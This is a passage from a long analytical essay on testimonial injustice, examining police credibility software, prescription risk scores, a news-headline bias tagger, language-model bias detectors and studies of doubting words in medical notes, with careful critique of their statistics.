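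Doctors pick up one another's impressions of patients in the same way. Somnath Saha, who co-wrote *Do Words Matter?*, told Undark (*The Invisible Effect Medical Notes Could Have on Care*, 2023) that a negative note can give the next clinician a bad opinion of a patient before they meet. He also thinks that some unflattering facts belong in the record. If a patient isn't taking her medicine, the next doctor needs to know, or he may prescribe too much.

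People also use labels for new purposes. *Preoperative NarxCare overdose risk scores greater than 100* (2026) examined whether the scores predict how satisfied patients will be after a hip replacement. Surgeons may find that useful, but a score meant for assessing overdose risk could then influence who gets an operation.

Reusing labels as training data can hide their mistakes completely. The first police force's software flagged 140 of 1,000 reports, and 95 of those came from honest people. If busy detectives close all 140 files as false and the developers train the next version on the closed files, the training data will count the 95 honest complainants as liars and the five liars the software missed as honest. The recorded rate of false reports will be 14%, although the true rate is 5%. Anyone who checked the old software against these records would find no mistakes.

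A refusal can raise a patient's score. If Kathryn's doctor turns her away and she finds another who will prescribe, she has one more prescriber and perhaps one more pharmacy. Suppose this change raises the scores of the patient in Bamboo Health's example from 77 to 90 for prescribers and from 61 to 80 for pharmacies. Her average would rise from 63 to 67, even though her dose hasn't increased. She would then look more like someone shopping around for drugs to the next doctor, partly because the last one didn't believe her.

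*Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* (2025), a paper from the University of Groningen, draws on research into workplace discrimination to discuss credibility deficits that eventually come true. An employer who wrongly thinks a group lacks skill may give its members less training and fewer chances to practise. They then become less skilled than their colleagues, and the low opinion becomes accurate. The paper traces such deficits to ordinary errors of thinking and to beliefs that people hold because they want to. It argues that the victims may also lose trust in their own judgement and respect for themselves as thinkers.

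Something similar could happen to Marta. After one detective has treated her as a liar, she may report the next robbery late, leave out details she fears he will mock, and say "I think" about things she saw clearly. Her second statement would then be less reliable than her first. A detective who gives her 60% credibility this time may be weighing the evidence correctly, and the calculation that showed a deficit the first time would show none now. This is a serious limit of audits that only compare labels with present facts, because seeing the injustice requires looking at how the police treated her before.

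### Seeing, answering and erasing a label

People can't dispute a label they don't know about. Since April 2021, US rules have required healthcare providers to give patients immediate electronic access to their notes on request, with exceptions for cases such as a substantial risk of harm (Blease, Salmi and colleagues, 2021, *Patients, clinicians and open notes*). In Sweden, more than 4.5 million of about ten million people had read their notes online by 2021. Many clinicians opposed the change because they expected patients to be confused or anxious. Blease and colleagues argue that this attitude is itself a testimonial injustice.

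Letting patients read their notes also has a drawback, because doctors may leave things out. One British doctor worried that colleagues would omit, for example, a mismatch between symptoms and signs. If doctors pass on their doubts by telephone instead, patients will find those doubts even harder to answer. Still, it is better for the patient to be able to see a written doubt, and knowing she may read it gives the doctor a reason to record what he observed and leave out insults.

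Kathryn also needs to know the reasons for her score. She can't answer a bare score of 632, but if she is told that she had 15 prescribers in two years, she can explain that nine of them worked at the same clinic. Her explanation has to reach someone with power over the decision before he makes it. An appeal that succeeds three weeks after a hospital has sent her home can't relieve the pain she had that night. And if her doctor thinks he will lose his licence for believing her, a right to reply won't help much until the authorities change how they judge doctors.

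Erasing a label everywhere is harder than correcting it in one record. American patients can ask a healthcare provider to amend a record and, if the provider refuses, can have a statement of disagreement added. But Kathryn's score came from a state prescription database, so a note in the hospital's file wouldn't change it. The EU's 2016 directive on police data gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. Marta might struggle to use it, because "probably false, 57%" is an accurate record of what the software calculated. It would help her more if the police had to delete the label once camera footage confirmed the robbery, tell everyone who had received a copy, and keep the old label out of future training data.

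### Human review and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI systems that police use "as polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk but does not ban them. It also classifies systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations as high-risk. The Act does not define "similar tools", but software like VeriPol, which the Spanish police have since dropped, would probably fit at least one of these categories. Such tools are also high-risk when migration and asylum authorities use them.

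The makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and explain the systems' limits to users. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them, stay aware of automation bias and override their output. If a decision based on such a system significantly affects someone, that person can ask for an explanation of the system's role, unless other laws restrict this right. The right applies only after the decision, so it does not let the person respond beforehand.

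The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for tools of this kind, so a complainant would need to check which date applies. The original text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

The Act relies heavily on human oversight, but von Schenk and colleagues' results suggest that this only partly protects honest people. The software alone would have labeled 47% of the honest writers as liars, while the people who always saw its verdict accused 24%. But those people also missed 63% of the liars, compared with 19% for the software, and were less accurate overall. They seem to have protected honest writers mainly by being reluctant to accuse anyone, since people without the software were no better than chance at telling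 lies from truth. A detective with forty cases and a reason to close some of them may be less reluctant. He would be a better safeguard if he had to ring Marta or look for the street camera before acting on the flag.

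## Flagging unjust wording in news headlines

Andrews and Chiazor designed their tool for editors to use before publication, when a headline is still easy to change. The editor types in the headline, and the tool highlights one word, scores how likely it is to be biased, and suggests a stereotype that the headline may bring to mind. For "Meghan Markle spent a staggering £38,000 on her clothes for a charity trip", it highlights "staggering" with a score above 99.9% and suggests "personal spending habits".

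### From headline to flag

The software first checks that the headline has at least three words, since a shorter one gives too little context. A classifier called the tagger then estimates the probability that each word is biased:

Pᵢ = σ(bᵢWᵇ + eᵢWᵉ + b)

The subscript i is the word's position in the headline. The tagger uses the language model BERT to get bᵢ, a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning in this context. The list eᵢ is based on features that linguists associate with slanted writing, such as the word's part of speech or whether it is an assertive verb. Wᵇ and Wᵉ are weights learned in training, and the b at the end is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability, as in VeriPol. For "staggering", the total must have been about 7.6, which gives a probability of 0.9995.

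The tagger calculates the second list with eᵢ = ReLU(fᵢWⁱⁿ), where fᵢ holds the raw linguistic features, Wⁱⁿ is another set of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

The tagger returns only the highest-scoring word, so it highlights a word even in a harmless headline. In one about Kate Middleton and Prince William moving house, it highlighted "packed", although it gave that word only a 48% chance of being biased.

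The software then looks the word up in researchers' lists of different kinds of slanted language. "Staggering" is on a list of subjective words. If a word isn't listed, the software tries its dictionary form and its stem. If none of these is listed, it labels the word "regular".

Meanwhile, two language models, CO-STAR and Social Bias Frames, generate six stereotypes and three broader "stereotype concepts" from the headline. The software ranks them by cosine similarity, a score that is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. The top stereotype was "personal spending habits", at 0.35, and the top concept was "women should spend money on clothes", at 0.49. But the headline criticises Meghan for spending money on clothes, which is nearly the opposite. Two texts can score as similar because they share a topic, even if neither implies the other.

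### How accurate the tagger is

Andrews and Chiazor trained the tagger on 23,000 samples from Wikipedia and compared three versions. The first used only BERT's representation of each word, the second added the linguistic features, and the third also recorded whether a sentence had "too much information", defined as more than two adjectives and adverbs. The headline about Meghan's clothes has only one such word, "staggering". The table gives each version's accuracy after one, two and three passes through the training data.

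| Version | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only | 72.54% | 72.39% | 73.13% |
| With linguistic features | 75.04% | 74.16% | 72.83% |
| With "too much information" as well | 74.79% | 74.63% | 74.63% |

They kept the third version after two passes because it had the lowest loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Its accuracy was slightly lower than the second version's best. The second version's accuracy varied by more than two points between passes, so the table is weak evidence that either addition helps.

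An accuracy of about 75% is still good for this task. Andrews and Chiazor cite a 2013 study in which paid online workers identified the biased word in a sentence at most 37.39% of the time. But the tagger learned to find words that a Wikipedia editor would change, and many of those words do nobody an injustice, such as "magnificent" in a description of a bridge. Andrews and Chiazor acknowledge that their training data contain little about the injustices they want to detect.

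Some of its choices in headlines are clearly mistakes. In "Kate Middleton Wore a Bardot Dress to the 'Top Gun' Premiere", it highlighted "top", part of a film title, with a score of 93%, and the word lists classified the word as positive and subjective. It shortened "debunks" to "bunks", which the lists treat as negative. In a headline that began by calling Harry and Meghan's trademarks a "right royal cash in", it rated "markle" as the most biased word.

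### The two women's headlines

For their main test, Andrews and Chiazor chose ten headlines about Meghan and ten about Kate on similar topics, such as clothes, pregnancy and wedding flowers. They concluded that the negative headlines were mostly about Meghan. They also found that the tagged words in these headlines were often positive, which they took as a sign of sarcasm. For example, "beloved" appeared in a headline linking Meghan's favourite avocados to human rights abuses.

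That headline is sarcastic, but the overall contrast is much weaker than the paper suggests. The software rated four of Meghan's headlines negative and six neutral. For Kate, the paper's text mentions one negative headline, but its table lists three, along with six neutral and one positive. Four negative headlines against three is no evidence that the software detected worse treatment of Meghan.

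The choice of headlines would have limited the test even if the difference had been larger. Most came from articles that other outlets had already criticised as unfair. One of these outlets, BuzzFeed News, had collected 20 stories that "appear to show a double standard", including pairs about avocados and baby bumps. If researchers choose headlines because people think they are unfair to Meghan and the tool flags them, its results match those people's judgement. The test doesn't measure how often the press treats her unfairly, or how often the tool would flag ordinary headlines by mistake.

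A double standard can also be invisible in any single headline, and the tagger scores headlines one at a time. It gave "staggering" in the headline about Meghan's clothes almost the same score as "astonishing" in one about Kate's £100,000 dress, although the first headline makes the cost look extravagant and the second is about the dress that won a prince's heart. BuzzFeed News found a clearer case in the Express, which praised the lily of the valley in Kate's wedding bouquet and later warned that the same flower at Meghan's wedding could have been deadly to the bridesmaids.

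The period from which headlines are sampled also matters. According to BuzzFeed News' *44 Headlines About Kate Middleton*, the press harassed Kate for years and began to praise her once Meghan had joined the royal family. A sample from Kate's years as William's girlfriend could have made it look as if the press treated her worse than Meghan.

A Guardian count described by Refinery29 (2020) is better evidence of a difference, because the headlines weren't picked for being unfair. The newspaper examined 843 articles published in 14 print publications after Meghan's wedding in 2018. It found that 43% of the headlines about her were negative and 20% positive, compared with 8% and 45% for Kate. Negative coverage isn't necessarily unjust, though, since some of it may be accurate and relevant criticism.

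Andrews and Chiazor also ran their tool on 1,645 recent articles, found by searching for each woman's name alone and with words such as "dress", "charity" and "money". Most of the headlines were neutral, and in these the two women had almost equal amounts of each type of biased word. Meghan had more in negative headlines and Kate more in positive ones. This sample is less selective and shows that the software can process many headlines. But one of the search words was "bullied", which could bring up very different events in the two women's lives. The paper also doesn't report checking whether the flags on these articles were correct, so the larger number of headlines doesn't make the tool's judgements more trustworthy.

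### What people chose

The survey of journalists, editors and teachers also compared the tool with human judgement. The 22 respondents said whether each of 16 headlines contained an injustice, then chose its most biased word, its tone and a matching stereotype. Andrews and Chiazor report that the tool agreed with the respondents 52% of the time on the word, 41.2% on the stereotype and 66.67% on the tone.

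The paper's table of results doesn't support the last figure, 66.67%. The table gives the respondents' most common answer for each of the 16 headlines, and the tool's tone rating matches it for only seven (44%), even if a tie counts as a match. No whole number of headlines is 66.67% of 16, so the paper must have calculated agreement in some other way.

The table also contains mistakes. The rows for Meghan's clothes and Kate's dress have the same answers with the same counts, including 18 votes for "personal spending habits", which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Kate's row is probably the faulty one, since her headline is mostly admiring. The same stereotype, again with 18 votes, appears beside a headline about Kate's favourite photo of her son. The tagger's choices for two of Meghan's headlines are swapped, so "casually" appears beside a headline that doesn't contain the word.

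Excluding the suspect row about Kate's dress, at least 15 people agreed on the most biased word in each of six headlines. The tagger chose the same word in five of them, once its two misplaced answers are moved back to the right rows. On the other nine headlines, its only matches were two ties and two fragments of the word people had chosen. So the tool did best where an editor would probably have noticed the problem anyway. Flagging an obvious word can still help someone on a deadline, but Andrews and Chiazor set out to find bias that people overlook.

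The tagger can differ from the most popular answer and still be right, though. In one headline, the question was why Meghan couldn't keep her hands off her baby bump, and "vanity" was a possible answer. Nine people, the largest group, chose "can't" as the biased word. The tagger flagged "vanity", which seems better because it is the word that implies a fault in her. Nineteen of the 22 respondents saw character injustice in this headline, the most for any of the 16.

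The result for stereotypes is much harder to interpret, because respondents chose from the four stereotypes that the tool itself had ranked highest. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed with the tool about 25% of the time. The reported 41.2% is higher, but we can't conclude from it that people would have thought of these stereotypes unprompted. For the headline about Kate and William "packing up the kids" in search of privacy, 17 people chose "children are targets of pedos". So many editors and teachers probably would not have written that if they had been asked to name a stereotype themselves.

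### When the stereotype comes from the tool

The stereotype models produced a suggestion for 19 of the 20 headlines. The table compares the highest-ranked suggestions for pairs of headlines on similar topics, with their similarity scores.

| Topic | Meghan | Kate |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive clothes | "personal spending habits" (0.35) | "women should be dressed like brides" (0.33) |
| Earrings | "black folks want to marry rich people" (0.23) | "women are sex objects" (0.16) |
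| Companies and trademarks | "royalty housekeeping are gold diggers" (0.37) | "women are property" (0.20) |
| Flowers | "women are sex objects" (0.17) | "women are property of men" (0.12) |
| Photos of a son | "sexual assault" (0.21) | "sexual abuse" (0.07) |

The headline about Meghan's earrings said she had "casually" worn a $16,500 pair again in New York. It didn't mention race. The models may have associated her name with race because so much has been written about her background, and then produced a stereotype to fit. The tool put a racial insult beside a headline that was only snide about jewellery. This would make an editor think about Meghan's race even if they hadn't been before.

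The output is supposed to report what the headline suggests, but here it is a false accusation that the journalist used racist wording.

Andrews and Chiazor treat stereotypes with a similarity above 0.3 as relevant, and 12 of the 19 fall below that threshold. Hiding these would remove the suggestions about earrings, flowers and photographs, but not "royalty housekeeping are gold diggers", which has one of the highest scores. That suggestion is garbled, but the headline did accuse the couple of cashing in, so an editor would still have to decide whether it reflects something the headline implied.

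Five of the seven stereotypes above the cutoff came from headlines about Meghan, which Andrews and Chiazor take as further evidence of how the press depicts her. But her name itself might lead the models to produce more or closer stereotypes. It would help to put Kate's name into the headline about Meghan's earrings and see whether the suggestion about race disappeared. The paper doesn't report such a test.

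The names in a headline may affect how a tool judges its wording. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (Hoxha and Qirici, 2026) describes experiments by Elbouanani and colleagues in which language models rated the tone of identical phrases differently when the researchers changed the politician's name. Using invented names reduced the bias. A headline tool could also substitute invented names before rating tone or looking for stereotypes. But some remarks are insulting only because of who they are about, and an invented name could hide the insult. The tool could check the headline with both the real and invented names and tell the editor when the results differ.

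### What newer models can find

Current language models can read a whole article and mark several passages at once. This should help, because a headline leaves out much of what an editor needs to judge it. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* found that a slanted headline had substantially less effect on how serious models judged a story to be when they were also given the body. In Meghan's case, the article might say who paid for the clothes or what other royal tours had cost.

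Finding the passages that may bias a reader is still difficult. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested six large models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 English news articles. Two trained annotators had marked passages likely to trigger one of nine biases in a reader, including stereotyping, and a third had settled the doubtful cases. The study used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the marked passages and flags few others. Given ten worked examples, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 at naming the biases present in an article, while the two annotators scored 0.75 when compared with each other. At locating the passages responsible, the best model scored 0.22 and the annotators 0.50. For stereotyping, the models averaged 0.18.

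The models tended to react to surface features. They often flagged an article for leaning on authority just because it cited an expert, or for exaggerating bad news just because it contained negative words. All six flagged a sentence that attributed a fact to a public health agency. The tagger made a similar mistake with *Top Gun*. Fettach and De Bie gave the models one-line definitions rather than the annotators' full instructions, and newer models have since been released, so better results may be possible. But a model that correctly detects a stereotype in an article and then highlights the wrong sentence would not show an editor what to correct.

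A confident score doesn't guarantee a correct flag either. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) compared two smaller programs that classify news sentences as biased or neutral. The first, called bias-detector, caught 80% of the biased sentences but also flagged 15.6% of the neutral ones. The second caught 70% and flagged 5.7%. Ghosh also measured how much each word contributed to the verdicts and found that, in bias-detector, individual words gave stronger support to false alarms than to correct flags. An editor who trusted that program most when a single word stood out would therefore often trust it when it was wrong.

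The base rate makes this worse, as it did for robbery reports. Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are biased. The first program would flag about 80 biased sentences and 140 neutral ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. The second would flag about 70 biased sentences and 51 neutral ones. It would miss more biased sentences, but journalists would probably pay attention to it for longer.

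Other new tools compare coverage instead of judging one sentence, so they are better suited to finding double standards. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to track what publishers choose to cover and how they frame it. Hoxha and Qirici analysed 8,358 Albanian articles from 124 sources with the model Gemma 4, and compared the tone of different outlets' articles about the same public figure. A similar program could compare how one newspaper writes about Meghan and Kate.

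However, Hoxha and Qirici's program gives each article a single tone score and assigns it to everyone the article mentions, so a sympathetic report about the theft of Marta's bag could count as negative coverage of her. The model's tone ratings also matched those of an older automated system on only 59% of the articles that both had rated, and Hoxha and Qirici had no human ratings to show which was right. Their results could help someone choose which articles to read more closely, but they can't show that an outlet has treated anyone unfairly.

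### Would changing the word help?

The editor might accept the flag and replace "staggering" with "significant", as three of the survey's respondents suggested. The headline would be less dramatic but still about how much Meghan spent on clothes for a charity trip, so readers might think just as badly of her.

Two experiments in *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) suggest that small changes in wording may achieve little. In the first, 179 American Republicans read ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal channel. In some of them, a language model had replaced emotive words with milder ones. The milder words didn't change how much people trusted the headlines, how complete they thought them, or how willing they were to consider the view expressed. In the second experiment, the model changed how the headlines framed the issue, and conservatives' ratings rose on all three measures.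 Liberals didn't react against the new versions.

The experiments measured trust in headlines, not opinions of the people in them, so milder wording might still have helped Meghan, but the results are a reason not to assume that it did. Feroz and Kunst also asked six language models to respond as if they were the participants. In the first experiment, the simulated readers reacted strongly to changes that had no effect on real readers. A newspaper that tested its corrections on simulated readers could therefore think they worked when they had no effect on its actual readers.

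### A prompt or a verdict

Andrews and Chiazor want editors to make the final decision, and their tool is easiest to defend when they do. A flag on "staggering" might lead an editor to ask whether £38,000 was unusual for such a trip, whether Meghan chose the budget, and whether the paper would have used the word about Kate. A mistaken flag, such as one on "top" in *Top Gun*, takes only a few seconds to dismiss. The stereotype suggestions are harder to justify even as prompts, because a bad one can put an insulting idea in the editor's head. It would be safer to leave them out until someone has tested them with the names changed.

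A flag is not enough to show that a headline's wording is unjust. The tool checks neither truth nor relevance, so it would highlight "corrupt" in a headline about a minister whether or not a court had convicted him of taking bribes. It also chooses a word in every headline, so a flag doesn't show that one headline is worse than another. A newspaper that disciplined journalists for their flags would be punishing some of them for accurate reporting.

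Andrews and Chiazor themselves warn, based on Goodhart's law, that their measures will stop being useful if they become targets. If a newspaper rewarded editors for low scores, they could improve their scores while making the coverage more unfair, by deleting "staggering", printing the £38,000 on the front page every time Meghan travelled, and never mentioning what Kate's clothes cost.

Some tools that rewrite the news already come close to this mistake. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025) combines detecting and rewriting biased language in American crime news, and points out that researchers often judge the two tasks by different standards. A shared standard makes results easier to compare, but it is risky if it is only a detector's score. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system that generates news articles and then tries to make them more neutral, measures "bias reduction" by how far a detector's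 score falls after rewriting, and reports a best result of 84.7%. The detector it links to is bias-detector, which Ghosh found too ready to flag neutral reporting. Some of the improvement could therefore come from rewriting sentences that had nothing wrong with them.

To find out whether its coverage had become fairer, a newspaper would need a measure that its editors weren't trying to improve. It could take a random sample of its stories about comparable events, such as royal tours or pregnancies, remove the names, and ask readers from outside the newsroom which person the stories treated worse and why. This would be slower than running a program, but the readers could notice omitted facts and irrelevant details, not just slanted words.

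## Measuring doubt in medical records and court decisions

Unlike most headlines, medical notes and court judgments often show whether the writer believed the person described, because doctors record what patients tell them and judges explain why they accepted or rejected a witness's account. Researchers can search thousands or millions of these documents for expressions of doubt and look for patterns across many hearers. Such patterns are easier to establish than prejudice in a single case.

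In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues searched 13,065,081 medical notes about 1,537,587 patients. The notes came from 12,027 clinicians at an American health system with five hospitals and were written between 2016 and 2023. The researchers looked separately for doubts about the two parts of credibility, competence and sincerity.

### Why "insists" needs a context

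In medical jargon, a patient who describes her illness is a "historian". Beach and colleagues counted phrases such as "poor historian" and "unreliable historian" as doubts about competence, and "good historian" as support for it. They counted as doubts about sincerity the words "claims", "insists", "adamant", "drug-seeking", "malingering" (faking an illness) and "secondary gain" (a benefit of being ill, such as time off work).

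A doctor who writes "he insists he has stopped drinking" suggests that the patient may be lying, while "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" portrays him as demanding but contains no claim to doubt. A program that only searches for "insists" counts both. At least two reviewers therefore read each of 2,337 excerpts containing the chosen words and decided whether the words concerned credibility. Their agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers used these excerpts to train a classifier, which was 92% accurate.

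Even the sentence about drinking is ambiguous. The patient may have said it three times because the doctor kept asking, in which case "insists" is a fair description. An officer who writes that Marta "insists" a man took her bag may doubt her or only mean that she repeated it.

### Where the ratio of 1.29 comes from

Beach and colleagues found words that undermined credibility in 106,523 notes, or 0.82%. Of these notes, 62,480 cast doubt on sincerity and 52,243 on competence, so about 8,200 did both. Doubt appeared in 0.72% of notes about white patients and 1.09% of notes about Black patients. (The paper's table gives slightly higher percentages, which don't match its own counts.)

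An odds ratio compares the odds of doubt for Black and white patients. These odds are the number of notes with doubting words divided by the number without. For white patients they were 53,616 to 7,385,988, or about 7.3 to 1,000. For Black patients they were 45,536 to 4,117,421, or about 11.1 to 1,000. Dividing 11.1 by 7.3 gives an odds ratio of about 1.52.

Some of that difference may come from where the notes were written rather than from how doctors see Black patients. Emergency departments produced 17.6% of the notes about Black patients but only 9.5% of those about white patients. Suppose that emergency doctors expressed doubt in 3% of their notes and other doctors in 0.5%, whatever the patient's race. Doubt would then appear in 0.94% of notes about Black patients and 0.74% of notes about white patients. The odds ratio would be about 1.28, even though no doctor had treated the two groups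 differently.

Adjustment removes differences of this kind by estimating how much each factor, such as the department, changes the odds, and then comparing patients as if they were alike in those factors. When Beach and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, insurance and the use of an interpreter, the ratio was 1.46. When they also adjusted for addiction, severe mental illness, the clinician's role and the department, it fell to 1.29, with a margin of error from 1.27 to 1.32. At that ratio, odds of 7.3 to 1,000 for white patients correspond to about 9.4 to 1,000 for otherwise similar Black patients.

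If prejudice makes doctors too quick to diagnose addiction in Black patients, a model that adjusts for the diagnosis will hide some of that prejudice. Patients with the diagnosis account for 16.6% of the notes about Black patients and 9.3% of those about white patients. The model also can't adjust for anything the records leave out, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than 1.29.

The table gives the fully adjusted odds ratios, each compared with notes about white patients.

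| | Black patients | Hispanic patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any doubt | 1.29 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Doubt about sincerity | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Doubt about competence | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Support for competence | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

The ratio of 0.99 and the two of 0.95 are too close to 1 to indicate a difference. For Hispanic patients, more doubt about competence and less about sincerity roughly cancel out, so an auditor who looked only at the first row would miss both. Beach and colleagues suggest that language barriers may explain the doubts about competence. They also suggest that praise may come from low expectations, with doctors calling Asian patients good historians because they expect people who seem foreign to give poor accounts. They acknowledge that both explanations are guesses.

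Every group of doubting words except "drug-seeking" and "narcotic-seeking" was more common in notes about Black patients than in notes about everyone else. Doctors were less likely to use those two terms for Black patients. Beach and colleagues suspect that doctors avoid them because they know the racial stereotype behind them, and hope that greater awareness could reduce the use of the other terms too. But a doctor who avoids a notorious term can still doubt the patient and write "insists" instead.

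### What the notes can't reveal

A reader can't tell from the words in a note whether the patient deserved to be believed. If a doctor writes that a patient "claims" Tylenol doesn't work for her, he may be unfairly dismissing her pain, or he may have good evidence that she is lying. Beach and colleagues accept that doctors sometimes need to record doubt, and they don't accuse any individual clinician of bias for using a word like "claims".

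If prejudice alone explained the ratio of 1.29, then about 22% of the doubting notes about Black patients, or roughly 10,000 of the 45,536, would not have contained doubt if the patients had been white. Nobody could tell from the ratio which notes these were. The other notes could also be unfair, since doctors might wrongly doubt patients of every race.

Evidence from outside the notes would help researchers compare patients who were all telling the truth. One of Beach and colleagues' examples is "she insisted she took her medication", which a blood test can sometimes check. Researchers could collect cases where the test confirmed that the patient had taken the drug, and see whether doctors had still written "insisted" more often about Black patients. The doctors would need to have written the notes without knowing the test results.

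Beach and colleagues argue that a difference in fewer than 1% of notes can still matter because explicit words are "the tip of an iceberg". Doctors can also convey doubt with quotation marks, or by setting a patient's statement beside something that undermines it, as when a note reports that a patient takes his medicines but doesn't know the dose of one. The researchers left out quotation marks and phrases such as "she says she has a headache" because these often express no doubt. Earlier studies found both more often in notes about Black patients, which supports the argument but doesn't establish how much of this language expresses doubt, since a doctor may quote a patient simply to be accurate.

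Beach and colleagues propose replacing "poor historian" with "patient is uncertain of some details". "Poor historian" discredits everything the patient says, when the doctor may have failed to get a clear account. With the replacement, the next doctor can see what is missing without doubting everything else the patient says.

### Do doctors need the concept?

Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023) argue in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist* that psychiatrists should resist calls to change their practice in the name of epistemic justice. They object that critics generalise from a few striking cases, many of which are already wrong by ordinary standards. In one, doctors committed a former nun to hospital for psychosis after she burned incense to ward off demons. A skilled psychiatrist should have distinguished religious belief from illness, so Kious and colleagues see no need for a new concept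 to explain what went wrong.

Kious and colleagues point out that psychiatrists don't have to decide at once whether to believe someone. If a patient says he is Elon Musk's son, the staff will probably doubt him at first, but they will also call his relatives and check his records. Sometimes a doctor has a duty to doubt. A patient in an emergency department may deny a recent suicide attempt although he has marks around his neck and a nearly toxic level of a painkiller in his blood. Kious and colleagues fear that doctors who are anxious not to seem unjust will feel they must act as if they believed him.

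Fricker's definition doesn't require this. *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence* points out that a doctor who rightly gives a patient less credibility commits no testimonial injustice. The fear is more reasonable as a prediction about how hospitals might use the concept. If software flagged every "denies" or "insists", a doctor could easily decide that the safest note was one that expressed no doubt, even when the next doctor needed to know about it.

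Kious and colleagues argue for a narrower claim than their conclusion suggests. They accept that injustice based on race or gender occurs throughout medicine and is wrong. They mainly oppose treating doubts based on a psychiatric diagnosis in the same way, because a diagnosis, unlike race, often bears on how reliable someone is. Beach and colleagues found that addiction and severe mental illness were also associated with doubting words. That association may therefore be partly justified, whereas a patient's race is no reason to think she is lying.

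Two replies appeared in the same journal. In *Epistemic justice is an essential component of good psychiatric care*, Aftab (2023) argues that Kious and colleagues concede problems that create a real risk of epistemic injustice, and that psychiatrists may underestimate this risk because their standpoint is limited. In *Epistemic justice is both a legitimate and an integral goal of psychiatry*, Radoilska and Foreman (2023) accuse Kious and colleagues of confusing epistemic justice with a quest for social justice that would displace good clinical reasoning. Both replies have a point, but evidence is still needed about how common the injustice is.

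*Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* (Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen 2025) concludes that nobody has yet agreed on a criterion for testimonial injustice in healthcare or a way to measure it. In a well-known case it discusses, a woman being stitched after childbirth says that it really hurts and asks about an anaesthetic, and the doctor answers that there is no need because he is nearly finished. He may have disbelieved her. But if he had one stitch left, he may have believed her and thought that injecting an anaesthetic would hurt more, which he should have explained to her. The paper concludes that researchers need to study both the patient's experience and the doctor's prejudices.

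By that standard, even 13 million notes are incomplete evidence, because they contain neither the patients' side nor a measure of prejudice. But with so many notes, the complaint about relying on a few cases no longer applies, at least for race.

### Counting words without their context

In *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records*, Andrews, Shah and Cheng used a simpler method on intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital. They searched for exact matches to words in four lists: evidential ("says", "complains"), judgmental ("claims", "insists"), negative ("combative") and stigmatising ("faking", "user"). For each patient, they calculated how often each type appeared per record.

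The researchers counted a patient as suffering testimonial injustice if her figure for one type of word was more than 10% of the highest figure for any patient. They admit that 10% was arbitrary. The cut-off also depends entirely on the patient with the highest figure. If that patient has 40 evidential words per record, anyone with more than four counts as a victim. If a new patient arrives with 80, the cut-off rises to eight, and someone with six no longer counts, although her notes haven't changed.

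Andrews, Shah and Cheng wanted to show that researchers can miss injustices if they consider race and gender separately. The idea is sound. Suppose doctors use doubting words about 30% each of Black women and white men, but only 20% each of Black men and white women, and the four groups are the same size. The rate is then 25% for both races and both genders, so researchers who compared only races or only genders would find no difference.

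However, their results are weak evidence that this happened. They found no violations of fairness when they compared races or genders separately, but found violations in 110 of 112 comparisons when they combined race and gender. The first test allowed one group's rate to be as low as 80% of another's, while the second allowed a difference of about 1%. The stricter tolerance could account for most of the new violations. Chance could also produce many of them. If 30% of the 512 Asian women in the data crossed the cut-off, random variation would typically move that figure by about two percentage points, or 7% of its value. The researchers left tests of statistical significance for future work.

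The ranking of groups also changed with the sample. In the full data, white patients came out worst, which the researchers attribute to white patients having many more records. When they sampled 500 records from each group, Black women came out worst.

*See Me, Believe Me*, a follow-up by Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva, replaced the 10% rule. A patient now counts as suffering testimonial injustice if she is in the top tenth for any of the four types of word. One extreme patient can no longer move the cut-off very far. But there is always a top tenth, so if every doctor in the hospital used half as many doubting words next year, about as many patients would still count as victims. The cut-off can help compare groups in one period, but it can't show whether doctors have improved.

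The researchers also added word stems and five synonyms for each term, and found 9,353,867 matches in the notes of 41,886 patients. That is about 223 per patient, which suggests that the lists mostly pick up ordinary medical writing. To see whether context mattered, they looked for negations such as "did not" before the words and found them in only 0.38% of cases. This check would miss "insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which contains no negation.

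They used the data to draw a graph of how race, age and gender might lead to each type of word. They then trained models to predict from these traits which patients would be in the top tenth. The models were 87% to 90% accurate, but a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 90% of the time, so these accuracies don't show that the traits predict much.

The study is more useful on rewriting. In one note, a woman "complains of" the worst headache of her life and "reports taking" an antibiotic about two weeks earlier. A rule changed the first phrase to "expressed concerns of", which is clumsy but harmless. It changed the second to "has been taking", which states her report as fact and makes a finished course of treatment sound current. A language model that rewrote another patient's note replaced "lives alone" with "lives independently" and left out that she was unemployed. A hospital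 might need that information before sending her home.

### Language models as readers and writers of notes

Most newer detectors look for stigmatising language, which is a much broader category than doubt. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) cites an analysis of 754 notes with stigmatising language, in which only 5.3% of the instances questioned the patient's credibility and 41.2% involved stereotyping. It also cites a study that found stigmatising language in 42.8% to 59.1% of hospital notes, depending on the type of note. These figures are compatible with Beach and colleagues' 0.82% because the studies counted different things.

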